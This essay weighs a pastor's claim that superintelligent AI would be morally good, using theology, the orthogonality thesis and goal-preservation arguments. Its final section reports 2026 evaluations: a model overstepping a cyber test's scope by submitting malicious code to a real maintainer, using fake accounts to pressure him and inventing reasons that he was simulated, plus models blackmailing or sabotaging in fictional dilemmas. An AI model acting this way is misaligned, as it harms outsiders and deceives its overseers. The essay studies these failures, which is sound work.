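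Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks that human-level AI would challenge some accounts of the image of God, including the view that it consists in people's relationships with God and each other. He expects comparing humans with AI to help Christians better understand what makes humans distinctive.

Benek told HuffPost that people are special to God because God loves them, which is close to Moore's view. In the keynote, Benek describes colouring with his four-year-old son. The boy is not very good at it yet and may one day be better than his father, but neither affects how much his father loves him. The Anglican's *Before we rewrite theology for AI* gives a strong reason to agree: if intelligence were the measure of human worth, people with cognitive disabilities would be further from the Kingdom of God.

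This is a good reply, but if redemption depends on God's love rather than intelligence, then an AI's great intelligence is no reason to expect God to save it. Benek needs to explain why God would love an AI as God loves people.

Dorobantu's later article *Could Robots Become Religious?* (2024) offers an explanation that Benek could use. It distinguishes the praise that the Bible asks of all creation, including trees and rocks, from a personal relationship with God. Dorobantu suggests that God chose humans because only they were capable of such a relationship. If another creature became capable of it, God would presumably want a relationship with that creature too. Dorobantu thinks this capacity would require at least sentience, along with some intelligence and moral reasoning, and perhaps also limits such as vulnerability, mortality and even a ceiling on rational ability. The AI Benek describes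 has feelings, but being "exponentially more intelligent" could count against it if Dorobantu is right about the ceiling.

### Whether an AI would accept

Dorobantu argues that God might welcome a religious robot, but doubts that there will be one. Human religion grew out of human bodies, needs and history, and its doctrines are only the most visible part of it. An AI, even a sentient one, would have a very different kind of mind and probably little use for religion. Geraci expects nearly the opposite in *Religion among Robots*, where he treats religion as one of the signs by which people will recognise general intelligence in a machine.

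It would be hard to settle this disagreement by asking an AI. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer and ordained priest, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because it mentioned God and called itself a "spiritual person". Dorobantu points out that such programs learn from vast quantities of human writing and can easily produce religious language without believing anything. If an AI asked to be baptized, a church would need evidence beyond the request itself.

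Prisco regards thinking and feeling AIs as persons and believes they could be saved if humans can, but he doubts that they would accept traditional religion. He would give them the teachings of all the world's religions and let them choose, and he expects them to reject the "petty, provincial aspects" of the traditional ones. He thinks they would be more interested in cosmology and the ultimate fate of the universe, and would develop their own versions of religion. This resembles the religion that Prisco promotes, so his prediction may reflect his own preferences as much as theirs. It still raises a difficulty for Benek, who wants people to encourage AI to join in Christ's work, because any AI autonomous enough to join could also refuse.

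## Whether a more intelligent AI would be a better one

Benek did not expect an autonomous AI to refuse. In the 2014 passage that Prisco copied from the Daily Mail, he expected more intelligent AIs to have a better grasp of morals and "the understanding to enact them". He thought they might then end poverty, war, famine and disease, "succeeding where we humans have failed".

The argument works best for disease. Almost everyone wants cures, and the obstacle is mostly a lack of knowledge, so a more intelligent researcher would help. War is different, because people seldom start wars out of ignorance that killing is wrong. Benek's phrase "the understanding to enact them" doesn't distinguish between these cases. It could mean knowing how to do the right thing, but that knowledge doesn't help a being that doesn't want to do it.

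Benek's complaint that Hawking overlooked religion, which International Business Times quotes, is a separate argument. If human belief will affect AIs, as he wrote, then they become good through human influence, and their intelligence matters much less. But he counts only the good that religion has done. An AI that learned from religious people could also learn from their wars and persecutions.

### How the prediction grew

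In The Christian Post, Benek places AI within a Christian account of how history will end. He describes two views common in American Christianity. The first is that the world can only get worse until Christ returns to fix it. The second, which also appears in his "All Christians" essay, is that the world gradually improves with human help. Benek holds the second view and rejects the first because he thinks experience shows that technology improves the world.

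This explains why he is hopeful, but it does little to support a prediction about AI in particular. Benek says that the gradual view does not deny "evil's activity or growth in the world". A malevolent AI could be part of that growth even as the world improves overall.

He then predicts that strong AI will conclude that war is not "helpful or productive" and will choose discipleship and spiritual formation, the shaping of a believer's character over time. He expects it to notice more ethical nuances than people do and to think exponentially faster, so its spiritual formation could also be exponentially faster. Unless people enhance themselves to keep up, he says, AI will be able to "teach us a thing or two" about following God.

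Whether war is productive depends on what one wants. It is a terrible way to help people flourish, but it may be effective for a ruler who wants a neighbour's land. Benek's AI rejects war because he has already assumed that the AI cares about human beings. The argument from speed has a similar gap. Thinking fast would help an AI study scripture, but much of a person's character forms through dealings with others, such as keeping promises and forgiving injuries, which happen at other people's pace. If an AI's character were developing badly, speed would also make it worse sooner.

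Benek gave HuffPost a somewhat better reason for expecting robot preachers to work for peace and justice. He said that besides having more information, they would lack the emotional and mental limitations of even well-meaning humans. People often do wrong because they are angry, frightened or tired, and a machine free of these states might behave better. But the AI Benek describes also feels compassion and sadness. He needs it to have only the helpful emotions, and he does not say why it would.

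Benek wanted global covenants to restrain dangerous weak AI, but he didn't ask for similar safeguards against strong AI because he trusted it to exercise spiritual discernment "just like humans". Humans have done great harm despite having that discernment, so the comparison is less reassuring than he seems to have intended.

### From knowing what is right to wanting it

The weak step in all these versions is from understanding morality to caring about it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

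One of his examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. More intelligence would make it better at counting. It might also master human ethics, which would help it predict the behavior of anyone likely to interfere, but that knowledge need not make it stop. It would also have a reason to protect its goal from change, since it would probably count less sand if it came to care about something else.

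Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and it allows for a kind superintelligent AI as well as a bad one. But Benek treats intelligence as a reason to expect kindness, and if Bostrom is right, intelligence alone is not such a reason. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, call the idea that better performance brings better morals an "unspoken assumption", though Benek stated it openly.

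Christians have their own reasons to doubt that a more intelligent AI would be a better one. Paul complains in Romans that he fails to do the good he wants to do. In the letter of James, even the demons believe in God, and shudder, so their trouble is not a lack of information.

Benek's best philosophical reply would combine moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who truly grasps such a fact is moved to act on it. On this account, a superintelligent AI would discover that cruelty is wrong much as it would discover a theorem, and would then want to avoid it.

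Bostrom gives several reasons why a more intelligent AI might not act morally. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI's moral beliefs would not be enough to make it act morally. If he was wrong, those beliefs might still lose out to a stronger desire. Or the AI might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts fully. This last possibility would also cast doubt on Benek's premise that a more intelligent AI would understand morals better than people do.

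In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung also rejects the reply from realism and internalism. He argues separately that an agent usually has reason to keep its goals, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason to keep wanting it, because otherwise they might join the other side. Dung therefore expects that a superintelligent system with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them.

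This argument is persuasive about an agent that changes its goals only when the change serves them. It is less persuasive against an internalist, who thinks that moral insight can change what someone wants even when the change doesn't suit their old aims. Paul, for example, stopped persecuting Christians after his conversion, although stopping defeated his earlier aim. If moral insight worked this way in an AI, Benek could be right. But he would need to show that it does, and human conversions are weak evidence about a mind that may be built very differently.

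Benek could also reply that the AI he describes has love and compassion as well as intelligence, so it would have some motive to do good. But then its compassion, rather than its intelligence, would explain its conduct, and someone would first have to succeed in giving it compassion. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values.

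A more religious answer is that God would change what the AI wants. Benek ends the Christian Post essay by saying that Christ, through the Holy Spirit, can use all of creation to reconcile the world to God. If the Spirit formed an AI's character, the orthogonality thesis would be no obstacle, since Bostrom's argument does not rule out a change of goals from outside. This reply may fit Benek's beliefs best, but it makes the AI's intelligence mostly irrelevant, because God could form the character of a less intelligent AI just as well. Christians also believe that the Spirit works in people who continue to sin, so the Spirit's presence would not guarantee the good behaviour that Benek predicts.

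### Correcting an AI and giving it values

If Benek's prediction were wrong, people might have trouble finding out. Clarence Page asked in West Hawaii Today who would correct a supercomputer that had gone astray. This question is especially hard for Benek because he expects AI to see moral truths that humans miss. If such an AI recommended something that seemed monstrous, it might have gone wrong, or its critics might be less perceptive than it was. Anyone who had already accepted the AI as the better judge would find it hard to tell which.

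A church could test the AI's advice against scripture and tradition, as it would a human preacher's. But Benek hopes to learn something new from AI about following God, and a test that rejected everything unfamiliar would rule that out.

By September 2017, Benek was relying on people to give AI Christian values. In *Deus ex machina*, a Guardian article from that month, Solon (2017) reports that Benek regarded advanced AI as another technology, created by humans under God's guidance, that people can use for good or evil. Solon's own word for giving AI these values, "imbued", may make Benek's view sound more like programming than he meant.

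This position is more defensible than the one from 2014, because if intelligence does not supply good values, people should try to. But it gives up much of the earlier promise. An AI that gets its morals from Christians may apply them more consistently than they do, but it is less obvious that it would lead them to new levels of holiness. Christians would also have to agree on which values to give it, and churches disagree about issues such as war.

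Benek suggested that people who reject organised religion could still accept "do unto others". That rule is harder for a machine to apply than for a person, because it depends on consulting one's own wishes. An AI that didn't mind being switched off would learn little from its own wishes about why people object to being killed.

### Evidence from AI systems in 2026

No existing AI is known to be the sentient being Benek had in mind, so the behaviour of current systems cannot settle whether his prediction is true. It is relevant to whether greater capability leads to good conduct, because these systems can discuss ethics fluently and can also act for hours with little supervision.

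In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

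Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the attack in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or stopped to ask it about the maintainer. When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. After they added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three runs out of 25. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said real people would be harmed.

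This looks very much like knowing what is right and not doing it. Benek's defenders could reply that the model did not really know while it was working, since its reasoning often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. Every model that made attacks also made many without any explicit reasoning about real harm. But the excuses were poor, and Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so its greater ability did not make its reasoning more honest.

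In a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, though Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Weaker models may have attacked less partly because they ran into practical obstacles. The pattern does not show that intelligence makes AI worse. Anthropic's later models attacked rarely or never, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their ethics, and may have behaved better for that reason.

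Benek can take more encouragement from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It reports experiments on older Claude models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding reasoning about ethics and values to the examples reduced it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well as the best of these methods, with much less data. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

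Teaching a model why an action is right can improve what it does, which is part of what Benek believed. But the improvement came from values people chose and lessons they designed, much as he proposed in 2017, rather than from greater intelligence. The researchers also found that an instruction to "stop at nothing" made a model behave worse without changing its abilities. Even Benek's remark that human belief would affect AIs now seems more plausible, although the beliefs that Kutasov and colleagues suspect of doing harm came from science fiction about badly behaved machines.

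In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models that learned to give good advice also behaved better. Mythos 5's good answers, however, did not carry over into good conduct during its long hacking task. Anthropic had used the same training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received some of this training before it attacked the maintainer. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem", whereas Benek expected such an AI to need the least help.
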